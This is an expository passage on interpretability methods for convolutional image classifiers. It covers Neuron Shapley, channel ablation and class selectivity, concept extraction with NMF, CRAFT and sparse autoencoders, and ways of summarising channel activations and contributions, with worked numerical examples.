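Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, computed Shapley values for the channels of whole networks. Let $V(S)$ be a measure of performance, such as accuracy, when only the channels in the set $S$ work normally and all the others stay fixed at their mean. For a network with $n$ channels, the value of channel $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

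The sum runs over every set that leaves out channel $i$, and the denominator gives sets of each size the same total weight. This is the only formula that divides the whole performance among the channels and meets three conditions: a channel that never changes performance gets zero, two interchangeable channels get the same value, and if two performance measures are added together, each channel's values for them add too.

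An exact calculation is out of the question. Ghorbani and Zou studied Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1 with 17,216 channels, and the number of possible sets has more than 5,000 digits. They used three shortcuts:

- They sampled random orders and removed the channels one by one in each order.
- Once performance fell below a threshold, they treated the network as dead and counted the remaining channels in that order as zero.
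- They kept a confidence interval for each channel and took new samples only where it was still unclear whether the channel belonged in the top 100.

In SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 channels, plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per channel. The third shortcut reduced this to under 10,000 for most channels and barely changed the ranking.

The second shortcut reduced the computation by nearly another factor of ten. This suggests that the network failed early in a typical removal order, so the values mainly reflect removals from a network that has lost only a small fraction of its channels. The values account for some redundancy, but two channels that can substitute for each other will seldom both be removed before the network fails.

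Removing the ten channels with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels had no effect. When channels were ranked by conductance instead, about twice as many had to be removed to reduce accuracy to chance. For the class "carousel", removing the top 20 channels by Shapley value left an accuracy of 8%, compared with 40% for conductance. Ghorbani and Zou report that the two methods take about the same amount of computation. The comparison favours Shapley values, because they are calculated using the same kind of removal as the test, but it still shows that a few channels can be critical in a network with thousands.

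Ghorbani and Zou trained another SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random channels during training and so encourages redundancy among them. Removing the most valuable channels hurt this network less than it hurt the original, but removing the top 30 still ruined its performance.

### Do class-selective channels matter more?

Much of the early interest in single channels came from detectors that seemed to respond to one kind of object. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such channels matter more than others. They averaged each channel's map over positions, then over the photographs of each class, and calculated

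$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the mean activation for the channel's favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is the mean over all other classes. The index is 0 for a channel that responds equally to every class and 1 for a channel that responds to only one. They then set each channel to zero and measured how much the network's error increased.

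In ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was −0.43, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. The early layers accounted for most of this negative correlation. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, the correlation was only 0.10.

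Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, the five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. The researchers suggested that highly selective channels might even be harmful, and that methods that focus on them might mislead, but they noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and not for simpler features.

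*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites work by Ukita, who found that removing units strongly tuned to one orientation hurt accuracy more than removing weakly tuned ones. An edge detector can be very selective for an angle while responding about equally to all classes.

#### Why the average hides the damage

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) repeated the removals and also recorded the accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

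Every class had the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops:

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}}=\frac{1}{365}\sum_{k=1}^{365}\Delta_k$$

The 23-point loss on youth hostels adds only $23/365\approx0.06$ points to this average. If removing a channel lowered accuracy by one point in every class, overall accuracy would also fall by one point, about sixteen times as much, though the drop would be hard to notice in any one class. A highly selective channel will therefore almost always look unimportant on this measure.

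Both studies can therefore be right. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective channels tends to do less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it does more damage to the class that suffers most. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing the channel lowers some class's accuracy by over ten points. Averaging hides such damage less in CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the average. The negative correlation there may arise because most classes rely on early channels with little class selectivity.

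With 365 classes and only 200 test images per class, some classes will show large drops in accuracy by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activation space at random, so that each new direction mixed many channels, and removed one direction at a time. The worst-class drops were smaller than those from removing single channels. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the specialisation, which is stronger in individual channels than in arbitrary combinations of them.

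#### Removing the channels behind one class

Zhou and colleagues also removed channels one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. After five removals, accuracy on that class had fallen by 28 points on average, and after ten by more than 40. Removing channels at random made almost no difference.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test on a VGG-16 that classifies places (*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, 2020). For each class, they ranked the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt performance on training images. They then removed groups of channels and tested the network on new images. The network only had to tell the class from all others, so guessing would score 50%. For "ski resort", the four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses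 and trees.

| Channels removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for the class | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for the class | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing the top four channels lowered the ski-resort score to 64.0%. Across all 365 classes, removing the top 20 channels lowered the average score to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by 3.6 points.

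Bau and colleagues tested both removing the 20 channels and keeping only those 20, which gives stronger evidence than removal alone. The channels were necessary for the class and nearly sufficient for separating it from everything else. The evidence for sufficiency is limited, though, because telling ski resorts from all other places taken together is easier than choosing the right answer among 365. The 20 channels also come from a late layer, where channels are more specialised. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports more mixed results, with some units important to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none.

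### Relevance and replaceability

The example of $\max(a,b)$ separates two properties that a single importance score combines: how closely a channel relates to the task, and whether other channels could take over its role. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured both in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between channels $i$ and $j$ in a layer of $C$ channels, and let $\rho_{T,i}$ be the correlation between channel $i$'s mean activation and the margin by which the correct class beats its closest rival. Then

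$$\text{relevance}_i=g(\rho_{T,i}),\qquad \text{overlap}_i=\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g(\rho_{ij}),\qquad g(\rho)=-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$$

The function $g$ converts a correlation into an amount of shared information. A correlation of 0.1 gives 0.005, while 0.9 gives 0.83, so near-duplicate channels dominate the overlap. A third measure, input capture, grows with how much the channel's response varies with its input. A channel with high input capture and low overlap should be hard to replace.

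Within a layer, input capture and relevance had an average rank correlation of 0.01. The other pairs of a replaceability measure and a task measure also had correlations near zero. Before training, input capture and relevance had a correlation of about 0.7 in two of the networks, so they become uncorrelated during training.

Safaai and colleagues then removed 2,720 channels one at a time and tried to rebuild each channel's missing activations from eight other channels in the same layer. Among removals that did noticeable harm, the rebuilt activations helped in 84% of cases and recovered a median of 69% of the damage. Recovery correlated more strongly with how well the other channels could reconstruct the missing one (0.42) than with relevance (0.23). This result is partly circular, because a good reconstruction is close to putting the original back. The gain was smaller in a more independent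 test, which predicted the harm caused by removal. There, adding information about the other channels to input capture raised the agreement from 0.13 to 0.17.

The larger differences appeared when they removed many channels, briefly retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it kept as they removed more. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against channels removed, for the best score of each kind.

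| Score for choosing what to remove | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replaceability score | 0.774 | 0.611 | 0.564 |
| Best relevance score | 0.694 | 0.543 | 0.464 |
| Size of the channel's weights | 0.454 | 0.706 | 0.420 |

The best replaceability score was a better guide than the best relevance score in all three networks, but in VGG-16 the size of the weights was better than both. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of replaceability, since one replaceability score did worse on ResNet-18 than both relevance scores. The main evidence comes from small images, and the measures only consider compensation within the same layer, although later layers can compensate too.

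A channel can be hard to replace without being important. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2019) scored how independent each unit is of the others in its layer. Class-selective units scored high but were not critical to overall performance. Such a unit may carry information that no other unit has but that helps identify only a few classes.

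### From channels to regions of the picture

Other experiments ask whether a channel linked to some part of a picture affects the answer. Shu, whose method traces channels back to the pixels, ranked channels by how far their reconstructed images concentrate in one region. If $\tilde V_i(u,v)$ is the image recovered from channel $i$ at pixel $(u,v)$ and $\mathcal R$ is the region, the score is

$$\text{ECR}_i=\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal R}\lVert\tilde V_i(u,v)\rVert^2}{\sum_{(u,v)}\lVert\tilde V_i(u,v)\rVert^2}$$

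The region was the tail of one Birman cat. Shu applied the channel ranking from that single photograph to every test photograph of the breed. With 70% of the channels removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail-focused channels were removed first, 0.83 when the order was random, and 0.88 when the tail-focused channels were removed last.

The ranking evidently picks out channels that matter for the breed, and it carries over from one cat to others. It does not establish that the tail itself matters, because channels whose images concentrate on the tail may also respond to fur or to the cat's outline elsewhere. The test covers only one region of one breed, and Shu reports no comparison with another region, such as the face or the background.

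In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) compared removing part of the image with removing a feature. The classifier was ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained to recognise 70 families of aircraft. A sparse autoencoder expressed each activation vector in the network's last 7 by 7 grid in terms of 8,192 directions. Sharma chose eight directions that seemed to detect recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and for each one took the 50 positions where it was most active.

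In one experiment, Sharma blurred the patch of the photograph at that position, or the three-by-three block of patches around it. In the other, Sharma set the direction's strength to zero, at that position or across the whole grid, and ran the rest of the network. As controls, Sharma did the same to a random patch or block in the same photograph and to a random direction.

| Intervention | Drop in the correct logit | Drop for the random control | Predictions changed |
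|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur three by three patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all 49 positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the larger block had 46 times the effect of suppressing the feature everywhere. Sharma concludes that the classifier uses evidence in these regions, but that the evidence is spread over many features. Blurring also removes much more than suppression does. Blurring a block over the landing gear removes the wheels, the struts, the underside of the fuselage and every feature that depends on them, while suppression removes one direction and leaves any that overlap with it. Sharma adds that the blur may give the network an unfamiliar kind of image, which would exaggerate its effect, and that removing features one at a time may understate the importance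 of the concept they share.

The controls are weaker than they look. A random patch may contain only sky, so the comparison does not show that the selected parts matter more than other parts of the aircraft. A random direction is probably inactive or nearly inactive in any given photograph, so suppressing it would change little or nothing, even if it matters in other photographs. Fairer tests would blur whole blocks near other parts of the aircraft and suppress random features that are as active as the selected ones.

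Blurring one patch also lowered the selected feature's activation by 0.31, and blurring the larger block lowered it by 1.58. Much of the input that activated the feature therefore lay outside the cell where it was strongest, as expected from the large receptive fields of late layers.

### What a removal can establish

If removing a channel lowers accuracy, the trained network depended on that channel's output, given the replacement value used and with the rest of the network left in place. Removing equally active channels at random and repeating the experiment with a different replacement value both help to rule out an artefact. If accuracy falls when zero replaces the channel's output but not when the mean does, the network may need only the channel's usual level, not its variation between photographs.

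If removing a channel leaves average performance unchanged, the channel may be unused, another channel may compensate for it, or it may serve a class that contributes little to the average. Removing channels in groups can reveal compensation, and recording results for each class can reveal effects hidden by the average, but nobody can test every group in a layer of hundreds of channels. Ablation can therefore show that a channel is important much more easily than it can show that a channel is unimportant.

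Retraining a classifier after the removal tests whether the remaining features contain enough information for the task. Shu kept a tenth of the channels in the last layer of a ConvNeXt network and trained a new linear classifier on them. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 88.2% to 87.5%, so these channels contained nearly all the information needed, although the original classifier may still have used the other nine-tenths.

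Removing a channel from a trained network also cannot show whether the network had to learn it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that discourages class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts that networks did not need to learn selective units, and that in some cases learning them made performance worse. A network that relies on a bed detector to recognise bedrooms might therefore have learned to recognise them by other means if training had discouraged the detector. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data, so a unit may have helped the network learn even if removing it later changes little.

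## Summarising a feature that occurs many times

A photograph of a dog can contain edges in hundreds of places but only one snout. To compare the two features, an analyst has to reduce each channel's map to a single number, and how that number is calculated can change which feature ranks higher.

### Sum, mean, maximum and count

Suppose a layer has a 28 by 28 grid, or 784 positions. An edge channel has an activation of 0.2 at 500 positions, and a snout channel has an activation of 10 at three positions. Both are zero elsewhere.

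| Statistic | Edge | Snout | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 30 | How much of the feature is there in total? |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.04 | How much is there per position? |
| Maximum | 0.2 | 10 | How strong is the clearest occurrence? |
| Count above 0 | 500 | 3 | How widespread is the feature? |
| Count above 1 | 0 | 3 | How widespread are strong responses? |

The sum and the mean rank a layer's channels in the same order, because the sum here is 784 times the mean for every channel. The mean is more useful for comparing grids of different sizes. The count depends on its threshold, and raising the threshold from 0 to 1 moves the snout to first place in the ranking.

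None of these statistics counts objects, since the three snout positions may be neighbours responding to the same snout. If the photographer moves closer and the snout doubles in width, it covers about four times as many positions, so the sum and the count may quadruple while the maximum hardly changes. But the maximum depends on a single unit, so one stray response can determine it.

Measuring a channel's importance for a class requires summarising its contributions instead of its activations. Suppose the activations sum to 100 in an edge channel and 30 in a snout channel, and each unit of activation adds 0.001 to the "Labrador retriever" logit in the edge channel and 0.1 in the snout channel. The contributions then sum to 0.1 for edges and 3 for the snout. Only the sum preserves completeness, since the channel sums add up to the layer's total. The snout channel's largest single contribution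 is 1, so the maximum leaves out two-thirds of its effect. The maximum and the count are still worth reporting because they show whether the contributions are concentrated or spread out.

### Summit and the case for the maximum

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an interactive system that summarises how InceptionV1 represents each ImageNet class. For each image, it takes each channel's maximum activation rather than its mean, because averaging may dampen a relevant channel's response, as it does when it reduces the snout's activation from 10 to 0.04.

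They then combined the images of each class. For activations, they divided each image's maxima by their total and selected channels, starting with the largest, until these made up 3% of the total. This selects fewer channels when one dominates than when many are about equally active, whereas counting how often a channel ranked among the top few would select the same number in both cases. A channel's score for a class is the number of images in which the method selected it, so a channel with a fairly strong response in every image can outrank one with a very strong response in a few.

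To connect the layers, Hohman and colleagues isolated the part of a later channel's input that comes from one earlier channel. This part is also a map, and they again took its maximum. They reasoned that classification depends on how strongly a feature such as a dog ear appears, whereas a sum might indicate how many places it appears in. For the tench, the resulting graph included a feature for hands holding a fish. BagNets similarly used fingers as evidence for this class.

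The argument for the maximum does not apply to InceptionV1's last step, which averages every channel over the grid. The scores in Hohman and colleagues' attribution graphs do not measure contributions to a class's logit. A grass channel could score highly for a breed of dog because the dogs often stand on grass. The maximum also hides inhibition. If an earlier channel only lowers a later one, its map has no positive values, so it is unlikely to appear among the strongest influences.

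### Choosing example images

Researchers often interpret a channel by looking at the photographs that activate it most, and ranking them requires the same choice of statistic. Using the sum raises the rank of photographs in which a pattern repeats or covers a large area, while using the maximum raises the rank of those with a single strong occurrence. Chen, Bei and Rudin observed that the sum works better for low-level features and the maximum for high-level ones, and proposed max pooling the map and then summing the results. For the earlier vertical edge, with responses of 3, 4, 3 and 2, the sum is 12, the maximum is 4 and this compromise gives 7.

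Achtibat and colleagues compared the sum and the maximum, and also proposed ranking photographs by the channel's relevance to the prediction, calculated with relevance propagation. Two channels of VGG-16 show how the chosen photographs change:

| Ranking | Channel 323 | Channel 126 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of activations | Maritime scenes | Round orange shapes |
| Maximum activation | Mostly dog legs with long fur | Bow ties and neckties |
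| Sum or maximum of relevance | Maritime scenes | Bow ties and neckties |

Channel 323 seems to detect the texture of water, which covers large areas, while a tie is small. To choose between the sum and the maximum of the activations, an analyst would need to know the size of the feature, but the analyst needs the examples to find out what the feature is. The choice mattered less with relevance. Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the sum and the maximum selected more of the same photographs when applied to relevance than when applied to activation. Selection by relevance is therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate.

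Choosing example images by relevance instead of activation can also change the interpretation of a channel. Channel 350 of VGG-16 was most active for brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but most relevant for alligators, limousines and crocodiles. In the photograph where its relevance was highest, which showed an alligator, it was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the photograph where its activation was highest, which showed an ambulance, it ranked 27th by relevance, with 0.8%.

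In a version of VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the photographs that activated channel 361 most strongly showed thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers. The photographs in which the channel was most relevant mostly showed written characters. Achtibat and colleagues traced these characters to watermarks in several ImageNet classes, including "safe", "mop" and "can opener". When they removed the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark in one photograph of a safe, the network's confidence changed, but they concluded that the watermark was not decisive.

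In a ResNet-34 trained on birds, the examples that most activated one first-layer colour detector were green, while the most relevant examples were yellow. These results can be checked independently against the filter's weights, which favour green and suppress blue. The filter therefore also responds strongly to yellow, which contains red and green but no blue. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at both sets of examples, since activation shows which pattern activates a channel and relevance shows where the network uses it.

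### Grouping channels and positions together

Summing over a channel's map assumes that the channel is the right thing to measure. Matrix factorisation instead looks for sets of channels that are active together, and for the places where this happens. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* first flattens the activation tensor into a matrix with one row for each position and one column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, then approximates this matrix by

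$$A_{p,c}\approx\sum_g S_{p,g}\,P_{g,c},\qquad S\ge0,\; P\ge0$$

where $P_{g,c}$ is the share of channel $c$ in the pattern of group $g$, and $S_{p,g}$ is the strength of that pattern at position $p$. The fitting procedure makes the squared error as small as it can.

Consider a 2 by 2 grid with channels for ears, fine texture and green areas. The rows below are the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right positions:

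$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2\\6&3&0\\2&2&2\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\\1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first group combines ears with texture and is strongest at the top right, where the dog's head is. The second combines green with texture and covers the lawn. Unlike channel totals and position totals, the factorisation also shows how the texture channel is divided between the two groups. The channel's value of 3 at the top right belongs entirely to the dog group, while its value of 2 at the bottom left is split equally between the dog and lawn groups.

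Because activation times gradient is linear in the activations, each group has a contribution:

$$R_g=\sum_{p,c}S_{p,g}\,P_{g,c}\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial A_{p,c}}$$

If the gradients for "Labrador retriever" are 0.2 for ears, 0.1 for texture and −0.1 for green at every position, the dog group contributes 2.0 and the lawn group −0.4. Their total is 1.6, which is also the sum of the three channels' contributions (1.6, 0.8 and −0.8).

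A public notebook for Lucid, a software library for visualising neural networks, applies this to the picture of a puppy and a kitten. It divides the activations of mixed4d into six groups, ordered from left to right by where each is strongest. The groups need 4,344 numbers to describe, compared with 103,488 activations. Their contributions are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
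| "Labrador retriever" | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 | 4.37 |
| "Tiger cat" | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 | −0.17 |

The total for "tiger cat" is close to zero, but the absolute values of its six contributions add up to 5.42. An analyst who saw only the total might conclude that the layer had almost no effect on that class.

#### Activations, gradients or contributions

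The factorisation minimises squared error, so its groups mainly capture the largest entries in the matrix it is applied to. For the Labrador on the lawn, the activation matrix will probably produce a group for grass, while the contribution matrix will not if the logit hardly depends on grass. The gradient matrix could produce a group for pointed ears, although the photograph shows none. The right matrix therefore depends on what the analyst means by importance, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* notes that a factorisation can also balance the three.

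Activations are never negative after a ReLU, but gradients and contributions can be. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a variant called semi-NMF, which lets the patterns $P$ have either sign and keeps only the strengths $S$ non-negative. Factorising the gradients is pointless in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 or ResNet-50. Each channel's gradient is the same at every position there, so the rows of the matrix are identical and one pattern reproduces it exactly.

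#### Why the groups hold for one image

The factorisation groups channels that vary together within a single photograph. The channels for ears and golden fur may form one group if both features appear only on one dog, but could fall into different groups in a photograph of a golden dog beside a black one. The first group in one photograph has no fixed counterpart in another, so it makes no sense to average its contribution over a dataset. Melander and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting groups to channel contributions from many images.

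### Concepts shared across images

Fitting the patterns to many images at once gives each group the same meaning in every image. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) did this for one class at a time. They collected images that the network assigned to the class, including its mistakes, and cut them into crops. They enlarged each crop, ran it through the network and averaged every channel over the grid, which gave one row of the matrix per crop. NMF then gave a set of patterns, called concepts. To describe a new image, they kept the patterns fixed and found the non-negative strengths that best reproduced its activations.

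For example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people using shovels. A heat map alone could have highlighted the astronaut's legs without showing what the network had detected there.

Fel and colleagues criticised an earlier method, ICE, for factorising the maps before averaging, which they said made grass at the top of an image a different concept from grass at the bottom. This does not follow from the positions-by-channels formula, because its patterns contain no position. In the small example above, a single lawn group covers the top left and the bottom right. The grass at the top and bottom would separate only if different channels responded to each.

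#### Scoring importance separately

A concept can be necessary for reconstructing the activations but unimportant to the answer. CRAFT therefore scores importance in a second step, with total Sobol indices. It multiplies the strength of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records the output $Y$. The index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_j,\ j\neq i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

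which is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other random numbers are fixed. It includes the concept's interactions with other concepts.

If the output is a sum of separate contributions, a concept's index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions. The dog and lawn groups, with contributions of 2.0 and −0.4, would score 0.96 and 0.04. The index measures how much the output depends on a concept but discards the sign, so a concept that contributes −3 would rank above one that contributes 2.

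CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to interpret into sub-concepts. It takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. In a test, people tried to identify which of five crops came from a different concept. Non-experts succeeded 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts. For experts, the rise from 70% to 75% could have been due to chance.

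A larger test measured whether explanations helped people predict the network's answers on new images. A score of 1 means that people who saw explanations did no better than people who saw none.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without maps for single images | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
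| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT had a clear advantage in the first task and a very small one in the second. No method helped in the third.

#### The 2023 framework

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main concept extraction methods all approximate the activations by a matrix of strengths multiplied by a matrix of patterns, but under different constraints. K-means clustering allows only one pattern per crop or image, principal component analysis (PCA) requires the patterns to be at right angles to each other, and NMF forbids negative values. Sparse autoencoders fit the same scheme. The table gives results for the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, averaged over ten classes.

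| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of strengths that are zero | Instability between subsets of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs best, but its concepts change considerably from one subset to another. K-means is the most stable but can't represent an image that contains two concepts. Fel and colleagues preferred NMF as a compromise.

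The framework treats the second step as ordinary attribution, with concepts in place of pixels or channels. In the penultimate layer, the logit is linear in the concept strengths $u_i$. Concept $i$ contributes $u_i\,(P_i\cdot v_k)$, where $P_i$ is its pattern and $v_k$ holds the class weights. Fel and colleagues proved that, in this layer, activation times gradient, integrated gradients and ablation all rank the concepts in the best possible order for tests that remove or add them one by one. The same linearity makes channel contributions exact in this layer, but here it applies to the reconstructed activations. It does not guarantee that the concepts are the right ones.

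Scores for single images also allow two summaries of a whole class. Prevalence is how often a concept is the most important one, and reliability is the network's accuracy on the images where it is. A single average would combine the two. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of images, and it also explained why the network classified an orange as a lemon. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, accuracy was only 40%.

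### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A small reconstruction error does not ensure that the network gives the same answer. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%. NMF puts most effort into large variations in the activations, while the classifier may depend on small ones. Their method adds a second term to the fitting objective:

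$$\tfrac12\lVert A-SP\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\Vert\,h(SP)\big)$$

Here $h$ gives the class probabilities, KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. With this term, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class in the test. For rabbits, the most important concept changed from the head to the fur. FACE is trained to match the model's predictions, so this test favours it, and two sets of concepts could match the predictions equally well but divide the importance differently. The CRAFT result is still a serious warning, because importance scores describe the reconstruction and mean little if the reconstruction changes the prediction.

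Sparse autoencoders can learn concepts from a whole dataset instead of one class, but their dictionaries are less stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several dictionaries on DINOv2, a vision transformer, changing only the random starting point. The average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.54 for a standard sparse autoencoder and about 0.93 for two variants of NMF. However, the autoencoder explained 90% of the variance, compared with 67% and 55% for the NMF variants.

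The solution keeps each direction close to a weighted average of real activation vectors. This raised the similarity to 0.93 while still explaining 89% of the variance. A test on ResNet-50 used images that combined four objects to check whether each kind of object had its own direction. The new autoencoder scored 96%, compared with 82% for the standard one and 83% for semi-NMF. An analyst who reports the importance of a learned concept should therefore check that the concept reappears when the dictionary is trained again.

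Several methods use named concepts or build a second classifier. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) starts with named concepts scored by an image-and-text model, then refits them to the classifier's activations. *ConEx* (2026) combines named concepts with automatic segmentation and outperformed ICE and two other concept methods in faithfulness tests. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) feeds NMF concepts into a second network that classifies the image. The concept scores explain the second network's answers, which may differ from those of the original network.

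### One total for rotated copies, or several

The same problem arises for a family of channels, such as edge detectors at different angles. Summing their contributions into a single "edge" total is appropriate if the question is how much edges contributed, whatever their angle, and if the contributions mostly have the same sign. A total also helps when averaging over photographs taken at different angles, since rotating an object moves its credit from one channel to another. The channels should be reported separately if the question concerns angle or if some support the class while others count against it.

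Two sums show whether a single total is adequate. Let $u$ run over every unit of the family in one layer:

$$T=\sum_u R_u,\qquad G=\sum_u |R_u|$$

$T$ is the net contribution and $G$ is the total size of the contributions. If $|T|/G$ is close to 1, little has cancelled. Suppose that edges have these contributions to two classes, with no cancellation inside either group:

| Class | Vertical edges | Horizontal edges | $T$ | $G$ | $\lvert T\rvert/G$ |
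|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Zebra" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| "Picket fence" | 1.2 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.09 |

"Edges contributed 1.5" is a fair summary for the zebra, but "edges contributed 0.2" would be true but misleading for the fence. An analyst should instead report 1.2 for vertical edges and −1.0 for horizontal ones. The ratio has no natural cut-off, so it is safest to give $T$ and $G$ together. Calculating $G$ from channel totals would miss any cancellation between positions within a channel.

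Channels that detect similar things may also need to be treated separately. For most of the button channels that Achtibat and colleagues studied, the contribution changed sign between "remote control" and "laptop". One button channel, 446, contributed little to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". Whether to combine channels can therefore depend on the class as well as on what the channels detect.

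Contributions can be added across a group's channels because each unit's share is separate, but a count of active positions should include each position only once, even if several channels are active there. In the earlier example, an edge crosses ten positions and activates three channels at each. Adding the channels' counts gives 30, while counting each position once gives 10, which better measures how much of the picture the edge covers.

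A family's total also depends on which channels the analyst includes, so the report should list them. For example, adding the double curve channels of mixed3b to its ten curve detectors could change the total for curves. To support a claim that the network needs edges, the analyst should remove the whole edge family at once and measure the effect, which can differ from $T$ in every convolutional layer except the last.

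## Whether a large activation means an important feature

An analyst can summarise a channel or a group by its activations or by its contributions. Activations are easier to get because they require only a forward pass, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a class. Many tools therefore rank channels or positions by the size of their activations, and some treat that ranking as a measure of importance.

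### Where the assumption appears

Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, stated the assumption openly. They used a large trained network, the teacher, to improve a smaller one, the student. Besides learning the correct labels, the student learned to match a map of where the teacher's activations were strong. To build the map, they assumed that the absolute value of a unit's activation indicates its importance for the image at hand. At each position they added up the activations of all channels, raised to some power $p$:

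$$M_p(i,j)=\sum_c |A_{c,i,j}|^p$$

A higher power gives more weight to the strongest activations. With $p=2$, the result is the squared length of the activation vector. Zagoruyko and Komodakis call these attention maps, but they are unrelated to the self-attention of transformers. The formula does not include a class.

The norm is used more cautiously in later tools. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows a picture of what InceptionV1 detected at each position and scales the picture's area by the norm of the activation vector. The area indicates how strongly the network detected something there, and the article treats attribution separately. Readers may still assume that the biggest pictures mark the most important positions.

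To train the sparse autoencoders that found the missing curve detectors, Gorton sampled positions in proportion to their activation magnitude. Most positions in InceptionV1 produce small activations, and Gorton wanted to avoid spending computation on them. Gorton also trained the group crosscoders on positions sampled in proportion to the norm of their activation vectors.

Sampling of this kind affects which features the dictionary represents well, although it doesn't measure their effect on any logit. A feature that is always weak supplies few training examples, and it adds little to the squared error even if later layers amplify it.

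### The case for it

The simplest argument is that a channel with zero activation adds nothing to a later detector that computes $\sum_c u_cA_c+b$, whatever the channel's weight. More generally, activation times gradient ranks units in the same order as activation alone if their gradients are equal and positive. The gradients meet this condition within any channel that supports the class in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1 or ResNet-50, so the position with the largest activation in that channel also contributes the most.

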